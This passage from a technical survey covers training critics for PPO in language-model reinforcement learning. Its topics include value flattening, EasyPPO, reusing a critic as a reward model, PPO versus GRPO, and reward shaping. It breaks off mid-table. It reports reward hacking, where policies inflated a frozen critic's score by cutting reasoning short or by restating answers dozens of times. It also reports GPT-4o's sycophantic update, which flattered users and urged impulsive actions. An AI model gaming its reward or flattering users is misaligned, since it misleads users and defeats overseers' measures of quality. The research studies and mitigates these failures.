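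*Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that two reinforcement learning runs can differ by as much as 10 points, which equals VAPO's lead over DAPO on the smaller model. In three runs, VAPO reached peak scores of 60 to 61 without crashing. This is good evidence that the method was reproducible in ByteDance's own setup, although three runs are few and peak scores make a method look better than final scores do.

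### A simpler repair

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made PPO work on long reasoning with far fewer changes. It used $\lambda = 1$, no KL penalty, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its critic started from the Qwen2.5 base model with a randomly initialised output layer, so it did not inherit a reward model's low scores for unfinished text.

For each update, Hu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 128 questions. The policy took one gradient step on this batch and the critic took twelve, at five times the policy's learning rate, so the critic could keep up with changes in the policy. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47.0% with GRPO on the same base model, and they needed about a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek. The training data differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect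 of the algorithm.

Changing $\lambda$ to 0.95 made the reward rise more slowly and fluctuate, and response length became unstable. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the same sensitivity with a smaller model on the MATH benchmark, where PPO was considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ and nearly as good at $\lambda = 1$. DeepSeek's engineers still preferred GRPO because PPO needed this tuning as well as memory and computation for a critic. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), another project, Logic-RL, found PPO with $\lambda = 1$ clearly better than GRPO.

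These results seem to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding that the policy does better with a $\lambda$ slightly below 1, probably because the experiments changed different things. Yuan and colleagues kept the critic's $\lambda$ at 1 and varied only the policy's. Neither Hu and colleagues nor DeepSeek's engineers describe using separate $\lambda$s, so their runs at 0.95 may also have trained the critic on targets in which the final reward fades with distance from the end of the response. Hu and colleagues' large batches would also have averaged out much of the noise that $\lambda = 1$ adds to the policy update. If this explanation is right, the critic needs $\lambda = 1$, and the policy can use a smaller $\lambda$ once the critic is accurate.

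Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, offer another explanation for changes in length. They assume that the critic's forecast changes only slightly from one token to the next. With $\lambda < 1$, the average advantage in a response of $T$ tokens is then roughly

$$\frac{r - V(s_{\text{last}})}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

where $V(s_{\text{last}})$ is the forecast before the last token. A long response spreads its final success or failure over more tokens. PPO should therefore favour shorter responses when they are correct and longer ones when they are wrong. To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5. The responses grew longer as the loss fell.

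This effect does not easily explain the collapse at ByteDance. Wrong answers earned −1 there, so a policy that failed most of its problems should have written longer responses. The reward model's low scores created positive advantages that must have outweighed this effect. Fatemi and colleagues also warn that at $\lambda = 1$ the effect of the critic's errors grows with response length and can make training slow or unstable. Hu and colleagues' runs remained stable, but in 2026 other researchers found that noisy returns and overly flat forecasts could still cause problems.

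Some recent systems combine the two approaches. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that carries out long tasks on the command line, trained with $\lambda = 1$ throughout. For one of its two main training runs, the team trained the critic for a full pass through a dataset before updating the policy.

### What carries over to preference training

The initialisation bias comes from how reward models are trained, so it should also occur in preference-based RLHF. Huang and colleagues' reward model, trained this way, gave unfinished summaries low scores. They still started the critic from it, citing 2023 work by Noukhovitch and colleagues as evidence that doing so can improve the first policy updates. Their summaries grew longer during PPO. Zheng and colleagues had seen little difference between starting the critic from a reward model and from a fine-tuned language model.

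Short responses probably explain why the bias did so little harm. In the invented example above, the first token's advantage would be 0.58 on a 25-token route and 0.37 on a 50-token route, a much smaller gap than the one between routes of 5 and 1,000 tokens. Many reward models also favour longer answers, which pushes the policy the other way. The bias is more likely to matter for chat models that reason at length before they reply.

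How much the final reward fades depends only on $\lambda$ and the number of tokens, so a learned reward model's score fades in the same way. InstructGPT allowed responses of up to about 1,000 tokens, long enough for the score's direct weight at the start to be negligible. A per-token KL penalty gives the critic some immediate reward to learn from, but the penalty doesn't indicate whether the answer will be good. Using $\lambda = 1$ for the critic is therefore sensible for long responses in RLHF too. The critic's targets will be less steady than with a rule-based reward, because they include the KL penalties, which vary as the policy changes.

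Direct tests on preference data are scarce. *Seed1.5-Thinking* used value pretraining and both changes to GAE on a mixture of automatically checked problems and prompts scored by a reward model. People preferred its answers to DeepSeek R1's on non-reasoning tasks, but the paper reports no run on preference data without those changes. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using one critic for both kinds of reward, which was feasible because both were on the same normalised scale. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also trains with both kinds of reward under the same PPO settings, and it avoids the reward model's bias by starting its critic from the base model.

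Dropping the KL penalty is much harder to justify with a learned reward model. Ouyang and colleagues tested several KL weights for InstructGPT. People rated the answers poorly at weights of 0 and 2, and the best results came at about 0.01 to 0.02. Those runs already included updates on pretraining text, so the penalty was useful even alongside another safeguard. *Where and What to Reward?* omits the penalty even with learned reward models, but a better critic cannot replace the penalty, because the critic learns to predict the reward model's errors along with its accurate scores.

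## 2026: new diagnoses of the critic and when it earns its cost

In 2025, VC-PPO and VAPO fixed the critic's initialization and training targets, which let PPO train on long reasoning without collapsing early. Some runs still failed later, and others did no better than GRPO. Work from 2026 attributes these problems to the critic's loss function, the responses used to train it, and the size of the policy's updates. A separate comparison examines when a critic is worth using.

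In nearly all of these language-model experiments, a program computes the reward, for instance by checking a final answer, and most have no KL penalty. The results therefore apply only partly to preference-based RLHF. The exception to program-computed rewards is a project that froze the critic and used it as a reward model, which the policy then exploited.

### Forecasts that stay flat

When $\lambda = 1$ and the only reward comes at the end, the critic's target is the same at every token of a response. To see how this affects the critic's predictions, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and cut 64 responses at 19 points each. The policy generated 128 to 256 continuations from each cut. The share that reached the right answer closely estimated the true value, as in Kazemnejad and colleagues' 2024 test.

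The true values often changed sharply from one cut to the next, while the critic's forecasts hardly changed and sometimes changed in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. It agrees with the 2024 finding that PPO's critic could not pick the best of five possible next steps. Value flattening also occurred in FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. With the training settings fixed, larger grids led to flatter and less accurate forecasts.

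Their first explanation comes from the critic's loss. Let $v_t$ be the forecast at token $t$, $\bar v$ the average forecast over the response, and $R$ the final reward. Averaged over the tokens of the response, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\text{mean}_t\big[(v_t - R)^2\big] = (\bar v - R)^2 + \text{Var}_t(v_t).$$

The first term on the right is the squared error of the average forecast, and the second is the variance of the forecasts within the response. For forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a reward of 1, the loss is 0.31, with 0.25 from the average and 0.06 from the variance. A critic that forecast 0.5 at all three tokens would have a lower loss on this one response, 0.25, even if the chance of success really did rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

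The identity is correct, but it doesn't by itself explain flat forecasts, because a critic learns from many responses. Suppose a solution has a 50% chance of success until the policy chooses a method. Half the time it chooses a good one and the chance rises to 80%; otherwise it falls to 20%. The table compares a critic that always forecasts 0.5 with one that forecasts the true chance, at one point before the choice and one point after it.

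| Critic | Fit of the average | Variance within the response | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| True chances | 0.183 | 0.023 | 0.205 |

The accurate critic has the lower loss despite the variance penalty, because its average forecast is closer to the results. In general, forecasting the true value minimises expected squared error. Flattening must therefore come from too little data, a network that cannot represent the true values, or an optimiser that doesn't find them. For example, a critic that can't distinguish the good method from the bad one gives both the same forecast, and the best single forecast is 0.5.

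The second explanation is of this kind. Neighbouring positions in a response share nearly all their text, so the critic represents them almost identically, and their gradients point in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues found that this similarity fell as the distance between positions grew. A response of 5,000 tokens supplies only one result but pushes the critic towards it thousands of times in almost the same way. The FrozenLake experiment also points to limited data or capacity, since the larger grids had more squares to learn with the same training settings.

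### Training the critic on three tokens

Their remedy, SP3O, applies the critic's loss at only three positions in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. It adds a fourth position, at 95%, for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and PPO computes the advantages as before. The scores below are average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks and six tests of general reasoning.

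| Model | Benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | General reasoning | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | General reasoning | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

SP3O beat PPO by a large margin on the smaller model and by about 2 points on the larger one, where it was ahead on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. The squared error of the critic's forecasts also fell, by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. SP3O trains the critic at these positions, so the figures don't measure its accuracy in between. On six selected prompts, though, its forecasts matched the true values better along the whole response.

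The ablations are harder to reconcile with the two explanations. The identity holds for three positions as well as 3,000, so sparse training still penalises differences among the three. Three random positions should also avoid most of the redundancy, because they usually lie hundreds of tokens apart in a long response. Yet random positions gave 36.6% accuracy, slightly below ordinary PPO, while fixed positions at 20%, 50% and 80% gave 44.7%. Reliable coverage of the later part of the response may matter more than either explanation implies. Without the extra position at 95%, accuracy fell only to 44.1%, but the repetition rate rose from 1% to 18%.

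Training rewards were higher with three, four or eight positions than with 16 or 64, which came close to ordinary PPO, though results varied noticeably between runs.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a flat critic could not bias the average policy gradient in these runs, because they used $\lambda = 1$. The damage must therefore come from noise in finite batches or from PPO's clipping, which can treat a token differently when its advantage changes sign. With SP3O, the policy's updates were smaller and steadier, which is consistent with less noise.

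### Unfinished answers

A response that reaches the length limit usually has no final answer, so its low reward may be a poor measure of its reasoning. Many teams therefore leave such responses out of the policy update, a practice called overlong filtering. PPO, unlike GRPO, also trains a critic, so engineers using it also have to decide whether the critic should learn from unfinished responses.

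Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, compared three ways of handling unfinished responses on open-ended programming problems, where better programs earn higher scores and there is no single right answer. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 problems, with responses limited to 32,768 tokens. When they kept unfinished responses in training, the reward collapsed repeatedly. When they excluded them from both the policy and critic updates, the average reward of finished responses rose, but nearly every response eventually hit the limit. Excluding them from only the policy update worked best.

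A short derivation explains the second result. Take one prompt, treat each response $y$ as a single action with reward $R$, and let $C$ be the event that the response finishes, with probability $p$. A critic trained only on finished responses learns their average reward, $V_C = \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$. This average is the sum of $\pi(y)R$ over the finished responses, divided by $p$. By the quotient rule, its gradient is

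$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y \in C} R\,\nabla\pi(y) \;-\; V_C\,\frac{\nabla p}{p}.$$

Since $p$ is the total probability of the finished responses, $\nabla p$ is the sum of $\nabla\pi(y)$ over the same responses. The two terms then combine, and writing $\nabla\pi$ as $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - V_C)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) \,\big|\, C\big].$$

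The right-hand side is the policy's update when both networks ignore unfinished responses. Training therefore maximises the average reward of the responses that finish, no matter how few do, so a policy can score well by finishing only when its answer is good.

If the critic learns from every response, it predicts the overall average $V = \mathbb{E}[R]$, and the filtered policy update becomes

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + (V_C - V)\,\nabla\log p.$$

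Suppose half the responses finish with an average reward of 0.6, and the rest get 0. Then $V_C$ is 0.6 and $V$ is 0.3. A finished response with a reward of 0.6 has an advantage of 0 under $V_C$ and 0.3 under $V$, so only $V$ reinforces finishing. The update is still biased because the policy never learns directly from its unfinished responses, but the bias shrinks as fewer responses hit the limit.

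The derivation assumes an accurate critic and one action per response, and the exact identity may not hold for each token. The derivation should also apply to a learned reward model, because it does not depend on where $R$ comes from. The fixed penalty that Huang and colleagues gave to summaries without an end-of-text token would likewise lose its effect if neither network trained on those summaries.

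### Noisy prompts

Filtering only the policy update did not stop every failure, and one run's reward dropped sharply around step 160. Zhou and colleagues traced the remaining trouble to prompts whose rewards vary a lot. If $h$ is the critic's internal representation of the text and its output layer is linear, the gradient $g$ for that layer has an average squared size of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2 = \|h\|^2\Big[\big(V - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R)\Big].$$

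The first term in the brackets is the critic's error, and the second is noise that remains even when the critic's prediction is perfect. Suppose the critic is off by 0.1 on two prompts whose rewards have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05. The bracketed sum is 0.26 for the noisier prompt and 0.0125 for the other, so the noisier prompt's squared gradient is about 21 times as large. As the critic's error approaches zero, the ratio approaches 100.

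EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, estimated from a group of 16 or 32 responses. In the example, the bracket becomes 1.04 for the noisy prompt and 5 for the quiet one, where an error of 0.1 is large relative to the noise. A minimum value for the standard deviation prevents prompts with identical rewards from getting enormous weights. GRPO divides the policy's advantages by the same quantity, which changes how much the policy learns from each prompt. When the division is applied to the critic's loss, the best forecast for each prompt is still its average reward, apart from a small bias because the same responses supply both the weight and the targets.

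Finally, EasyPPO splits each batch into four critic minibatches to limit how outliers affect gradient clipping. Clipping scales down any gradient longer than a set limit, so if one extreme response makes the gradient too long, the contribution of every other response in the minibatch shrinks too. With four minibatches, an outlier affects only a quarter of the responses. Smaller minibatches average out less noise, which limits how many times the batch can be split.

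The table gives each method's best validation score on a scale from 0 to 100. Search-R1 consists of questions that the model answers by running several searches. HL-Gauss PPO is an existing variant in which the critic predicts a distribution over possible returns.

| Method | FrontierCS (programming) | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| PPO, filtering only the policy update | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
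| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.4 | 63.1 | 42.3 |
| VAPO without its supervised loss | 5.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
| EasyPPO | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

Each score comes from one run, and ByteDance had reported differences of up to 10 points between repeated runs, so EasyPPO's 1.5-point lead over PPO on AIME is weak evidence. The evidence for its stability is stronger. Every baseline collapsed in at least one of the three settings, although the best scores don't show this, and EasyPPO collapsed in none. On the programming task, the team also repeated EasyPPO and its strongest competitor, which filters only the policy update, with three critic initialisations each. None of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the competitor's three runs did.

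Another experiment changed only the weighting of the critic's loss, by including or omitting the division by the standard deviation. Without the division, a run with one critic minibatch got worse and then recovered, while a run with four collapsed permanently. Both stayed stable with the division. The policy's update rule was the same in every run, so the critic's training was a cause of the collapse in this setting.

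In the same runs, explained variance was an unreliable guide to policy performance. On the programming task, HL-Gauss PPO approached an explained variance of 1 only after its policy had collapsed. On Search-R1, its explained variance stayed positive while its performance declined.

### Blaming the policy update instead

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the instability of critic-based training on long reasoning to policy updates that are too large and too noisy, calling it an "optimization artifact."

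Their evidence comes from 74 of their own PPO-style runs on mathematics that lasted at least 60 steps. They counted a run as failed if the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its next tokens are, fell below 0.35 times or rose above 1.8 times its starting value. Of the 29 runs with several gradient steps per batch, 23 failed. Of the 45 with a single step per batch, 8 failed, and none of the 25 runs with 1,024 responses per batch did. PPO's clipping never acts when there is only one step, so it cannot explain why the single-step runs were more stable.

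The runs were not a designed experiment and differed in starting policy, length limit, clipping range and reward. The group with 1,024 responses also used the team's final version of the reward. It helps somewhat that the failures with several steps came from three different starting policies, and that all eight runs combining several steps with the final clipping range failed. The entropy test also ignores accuracy, and some runs counted as stable got steadily worse at mathematics.

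EasyPPO's results show that taking one gradient step per batch is not enough to prevent collapse. Zhou and colleagues used one policy step per batch for every method, with 512 responses on programming and AIME and 1,024 on Search-R1, and their baselines still collapsed. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since the programming scores in EasyPPO vary continuously and by different amounts on different prompts, whereas the 74 runs all concerned mathematics.

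Both causes can operate at once. Repeated steps on one batch let the policy move far on noisy advantages. A single step on a large batch reduces that danger, but advantages from a badly trained critic can still do harm. EasyPPO's claim is better supported because one of its experiments changed only the critic's loss. Hu and colleagues had already kept PPO stable in 2025 with a single step and a larger batch. *Unlocking the Critic* gives good reason to try that first, but it does not show that the critic was harmless.

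### The critic as a reward model

Li, Li and colleagues went on to use a critic as the source of reward. A critic trained with $\lambda = 1$ on right and wrong answers learns to predict the probability that a response will be correct, so its prediction at the last token scores the whole response. Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO) freezes such a critic and uses its last prediction as the reward and its earlier predictions as the baseline. Despite the method's name, this reward is learned from labels. The critic came from 800 steps of ordinary PPO on Qwen3-4B, with about 563,000 automatically checked responses.

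Given a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect response from the later policy, this critic scored the correct one higher 96% of the time, or about 84% when both responses answered the same problem. After 256 tokens, its scores already distinguished problems the policy was likely to solve from those it wasn't, but its ranking of attempts at the same problem was near chance (53%). That figure rose to 84% after 4,096 tokens. The weak early ranking resembles value flattening, although attempts that have barely begun may also have similar true chances of success.

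The critic also had a length bias. Among responses to the same problem with the same result, longer ones scored lower (correlation −0.43). A policy trained on the raw score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps. Over the same period, the gap between the critic's average score and the true accuracy grew from 0.19 to 0.70, and validation accuracy fell by 17 points. The policy raised its score by no longer reasoning, which is ordinary reward hacking with a frozen critic in place of the reward model.

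The team's correction has two parts:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v(x,y) - b(\ell) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the critic's last forecast, $b(\ell)$ is a correction for a response of length $\ell$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The team estimated $b$ separately for correct and incorrect responses and averaged the two, so the correction preserves the real tendency of long responses to be wrong more often. They set $\tau$ to 0.5215, which gave the same share of positive rewards as checking the answers. On the 512 responses used for this fit, the resulting rewards agreed with the checker 93.4% of the time.

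To test whether the threshold was necessary, the team also trained policies on the score without the threshold, using length corrections of different strengths. Strength is the size of the length correction relative to the gap between correct and incorrect responses. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Reward | Change in response length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
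|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no length correction | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Score, correction strength 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Score, correction strength 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Score, correction strength 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| Binary reward, average of three runs | −2% to −7% | 25.7% | 21.2% |
| Checked answers (ordinary PPO) | flat | 25.0% | 21.7% |

When the score was corrected more strongly, the policy still exploited it, but by writing longer responses instead of shorter ones. At the highest correction strength, the policy went from stating its answer about 2 times per response to 68 times, and 91% of responses never closed their reasoning. The usual warning signs did not reveal this. Word-for-word repetition stayed around 1%, entropy hardly changed, and the critic's average score stayed close to the true accuracy. The binary reward worked better because once a response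 passes the threshold, raising its score further does not increase the reward.

Some drift remained. At the start, the binary reward accepted about one percentage point more responses than were correct, and by step 300 the excess was around 5 points. Using the real checker for a random half of the responses kept the excess to 1.3 points. In a separate run with a limit of 1,024 tokens, where almost no response finished, the raw score failed altogether. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, while validation accuracy with a normal token limit fell from 49% to 39%.

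Across four benchmarks, the policy trained with the binary reward averaged 41.1% and ordinary PPO 41.8%. The starting policy had already reached 40.0%, so neither method had much improvement to make, and the comparison is not a demanding test. Freezing the critic cut a 300-step run from 388 GPU-hours to 281. Producing the critic took about 940 GPU-hours, so it would take roughly nine runs to save that much compute, or fewer if a team needs the initial PPO training anyway.

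### Other ways to keep a critic

Several projects changed what the critic is or what it has to predict. Li, Li and colleagues mention GenAC, a generative critic that Shan and colleagues proposed in 2026. It writes text to arrive at its estimate instead of reading a number off a single output layer. This may help it judge a half-finished argument better, but generating text at many positions would take a lot of compute.

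SPPO, by contrast, simplifies the critic's task. As *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the method uses one prediction for the whole sequence, so the critic doesn't have to rank steps within a response, the task at which critics have done worst. It also needs only one response per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group. However, SPPO gives up the credit assignment to individual steps that was supposed to justify having a critic.

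A third group of methods aims to reduce the critic's memory use. SAPO, again according to Wei and colleagues, lets the critic share most of its network with the policy, as OpenAI did in 2019 before separating the two. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) trains "mini-critics" and reports that they improve reasoning. A critic with 0.7 billion parameters would take 11 GB, a tenth of what a 7-billion-parameter critic needs, and InstructGPT had already paired a small critic with a much larger policy. If a small critic works as well on long reasoning, the memory argument for GRPO becomes much weaker.

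EVPO tracks the critic's explained variance during training and uses it to switch between the critic and a group baseline. This protects against a critic that predicts worse than a constant. It would not have detected the HL-Gauss failures in EasyPPO's experiments, where explained variance stayed positive or approached 1 in a failing run.

### Alignment and noise

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use one batch size, and their results conflict. Wei and colleagues varied batch size, the critic's influence and task length together in more than 1,200 training runs. Only 96 of these runs trained language models, and the rest trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making the two-legged robot HalfCheetah run.

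Their account rests on two properties of a method's gradient estimate. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true policy gradient. It equals 1 if the method points the right way on average. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from one response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

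$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch shrinks the noise term, but no batch size can lift the cosine above $c$. GRPO's average gradient points the right way if it does not divide by the standard deviation, so its $c$ is 1, but it is noisy. With $\lambda$ below 1, PPO uses the critic's later forecasts. This usually lowers the noise, and the critic's errors lower the alignment. PPO should therefore lead at small batch sizes and GRPO at large ones. Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which the lead changes:

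$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2 - c_P^2},$$

where $P$ stands for PPO and $G$ for GRPO.

With invented values of $c_P = 0.8$ and $\nu_P = 500$ for PPO, and $c_G = 1$ and $\nu_G = 2{,}000$ for GRPO, the crossover is $(1{,}280 - 500)/0.36$, or about 2,170 responses.

| Batch size | PPO's expected cosine | GRPO's expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 2,170 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
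| 16,384 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

If relying less on the critic raises PPO's alignment to 0.95 and its noise scale to 1,000, the crossover moves to about 8,260. If a longer task doubles both noise scales in the original example, the crossover doubles to about 4,330. Longer tasks tend to be noisier because one final reward multiplies the gradient of every step, and the random variation in the sum of those gradients grows with the number of steps.

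The true gradient in this account is the gradient of whatever reward the run uses. With a learned reward model, perfect alignment with that gradient would mean following the model's score, including its errors.

In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues measured the true gradient using about two million simulated episodes. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a typical error of 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. As HalfCheetah episodes grew from 5 steps to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032. After early training, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every HalfCheetah checkpoint, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons.

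### When PPO leads

The language-model runs used Qwen2.5-3B for mathematics, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and Qwen3.5-4B for command-line tasks, with up to 64 rounds of commands. PPO used $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and VAPO's length-dependent $\lambda$ for the policy. In VAPO's formula, a larger $\alpha$ makes the policy rely less on the critic by giving the final reward more direct weight. At the start of a long response, that weight is about 0.00005 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.14 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0.51 at $\alpha = 1.5$.

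The next table shows the outcome for each setting. "GRPO from 256" means that GRPO leads at batch size 256 and every larger size tested. "Tie from 256" means that PPO no longer leads at 256 or above, and the two are level at the largest size. A difference counted as a lead only if it exceeded two standard errors.

| Task | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
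| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Tie from 256 | PPO leads | PPO leads |
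| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Command line | not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

The longer the control task, the later GRPO catches up with PPO, as the noise account predicts. GRPO overtakes PPO most readily when PPO relies heavily on the critic. When PPO relies on the critic less, it at worst ties with GRPO at the largest batch sizes, except on the shorter control tasks. Setting $\lambda = 1$, which removes the critic's later forecasts from the advantages entirely, gave almost the same control scores as $\alpha = 1.5$.

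On the command-line tasks, the average test scores were as follows.

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a batch of 128 did about as well as GRPO with a batch of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. Even with the roughly 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which the estimate leaves out, PPO needed less than half as much compute. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute. A critic is therefore worth training when responses take a lot of compute to generate and a team can generate only a few per update.

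The differences were smaller on mathematics. The best version of PPO led by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. At 4,096, GRPO scored 48.1%, and the two versions of PPO that relied less on the critic scored 48.2% and 48.1%.

The command-line results come from one training run per method and batch size, so their error bars measure only the variation across repeated tests of the same trained model. A tie may also mean that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. All language-model runs used a fixed number of updates and the same policy learning rate at every batch size, although larger batches often allow larger steps. Nobody has measured alignment and noise scale for PPO and GRPO across these language-model runs, as Wei and colleagues did for the control tasks, so the evidence for the explanation there is a similar pattern in the scores.

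The critics also had advantages that an ordinary RLHF critic lacks. Wei's team pretrained them and gave them information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution to a mathematics problem or the tests for a command-line task. In mathematics, this information raised explained variance at the last token from 0.53 to 0.97 but changed validation accuracy by less than a point. Open-ended conversation has no reference solution. In addition, none of the 96 language-model runs used a learned reward model.

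## 2025 to 2026: bounded rewards, updated reward models and hacking of verifiable rewards

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, with a badly balanced reward. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

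### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the week of the withdrawal.

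This can happen even when every signal works as before. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If the primary signal has only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64.

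OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward. If users rate flattery highly, both the reward and the trial will favour a flattering model.

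Neither post names the reinforcement learning algorithm or mentions a critic or a KL penalty. The episode therefore provides evidence about combining rewards but little about PPO. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each term added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. A better reward model might not have prevented this exploitation, because *One Bias After Another* measured five high-quality reward models and still found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

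### Bounding the score

If engineers cannot remove a reward model's errors, they can limit how much the policy gains from them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of reshaping the score before PPO uses it. They concluded that the reshaped reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response with one that the reference model wrote for the same prompt:

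$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models, so the new reward is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. The team used ten reference responses per prompt by default, although one also worked well.

A score equal to the reference gives a reward of 0.50, and a score one point higher gives 0.73. Going from nine points above the reference to ten adds less than 0.0001. A policy that already earns very high scores therefore gains almost nothing by raising them further.

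The limit also restricts how far the policy can move from the reference model before the KL penalty outweighs any possible gain in reward. Two responses from the reference model each have an even chance of scoring higher, so the starting policy's average reward is 0.5, and no policy can gain more than another 0.5. With the team's KL weight of 0.005, the penalty exceeds that gain beyond 100 nats. This rules out the heavy-tailed case in which a KL penalty gives no protection, but 100 nats is still more than enough for over-optimisation.

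A bounded reward also helps the critic. The slope of $\sigma$ is at most 1/4, so reshaping shrinks the difference between any two scores to at most a quarter of its original size. For a given prompt and reference response, the variance of the reward is therefore at most a sixteenth of the original. Dividing every score by four would have the same effect on the variance, but it would leave outliers just as extreme relative to other scores.

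Suppose the critic expects a response to score 1 point above the reference. One response scores 2 above it and another, through an exploit, scores 10. With the raw scores, the errors are 1 and 9, so the exploit contributes 81 times as much to the critic's squared loss. After PAR reshapes the scores, the expected reward is 0.73 and the two rewards are 0.88 and almost 1, so the exploit contributes only about three times as much. The critic must still predict the KL penalties, which PAR does not limit.

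Fu and colleagues ran PPO on about 43,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness prompts with four base models. GPT-5-nano judged the policy's answers against the supervised model's.

| Base model | PPO with the raw score | PPO with PAR |
|---|---|---|
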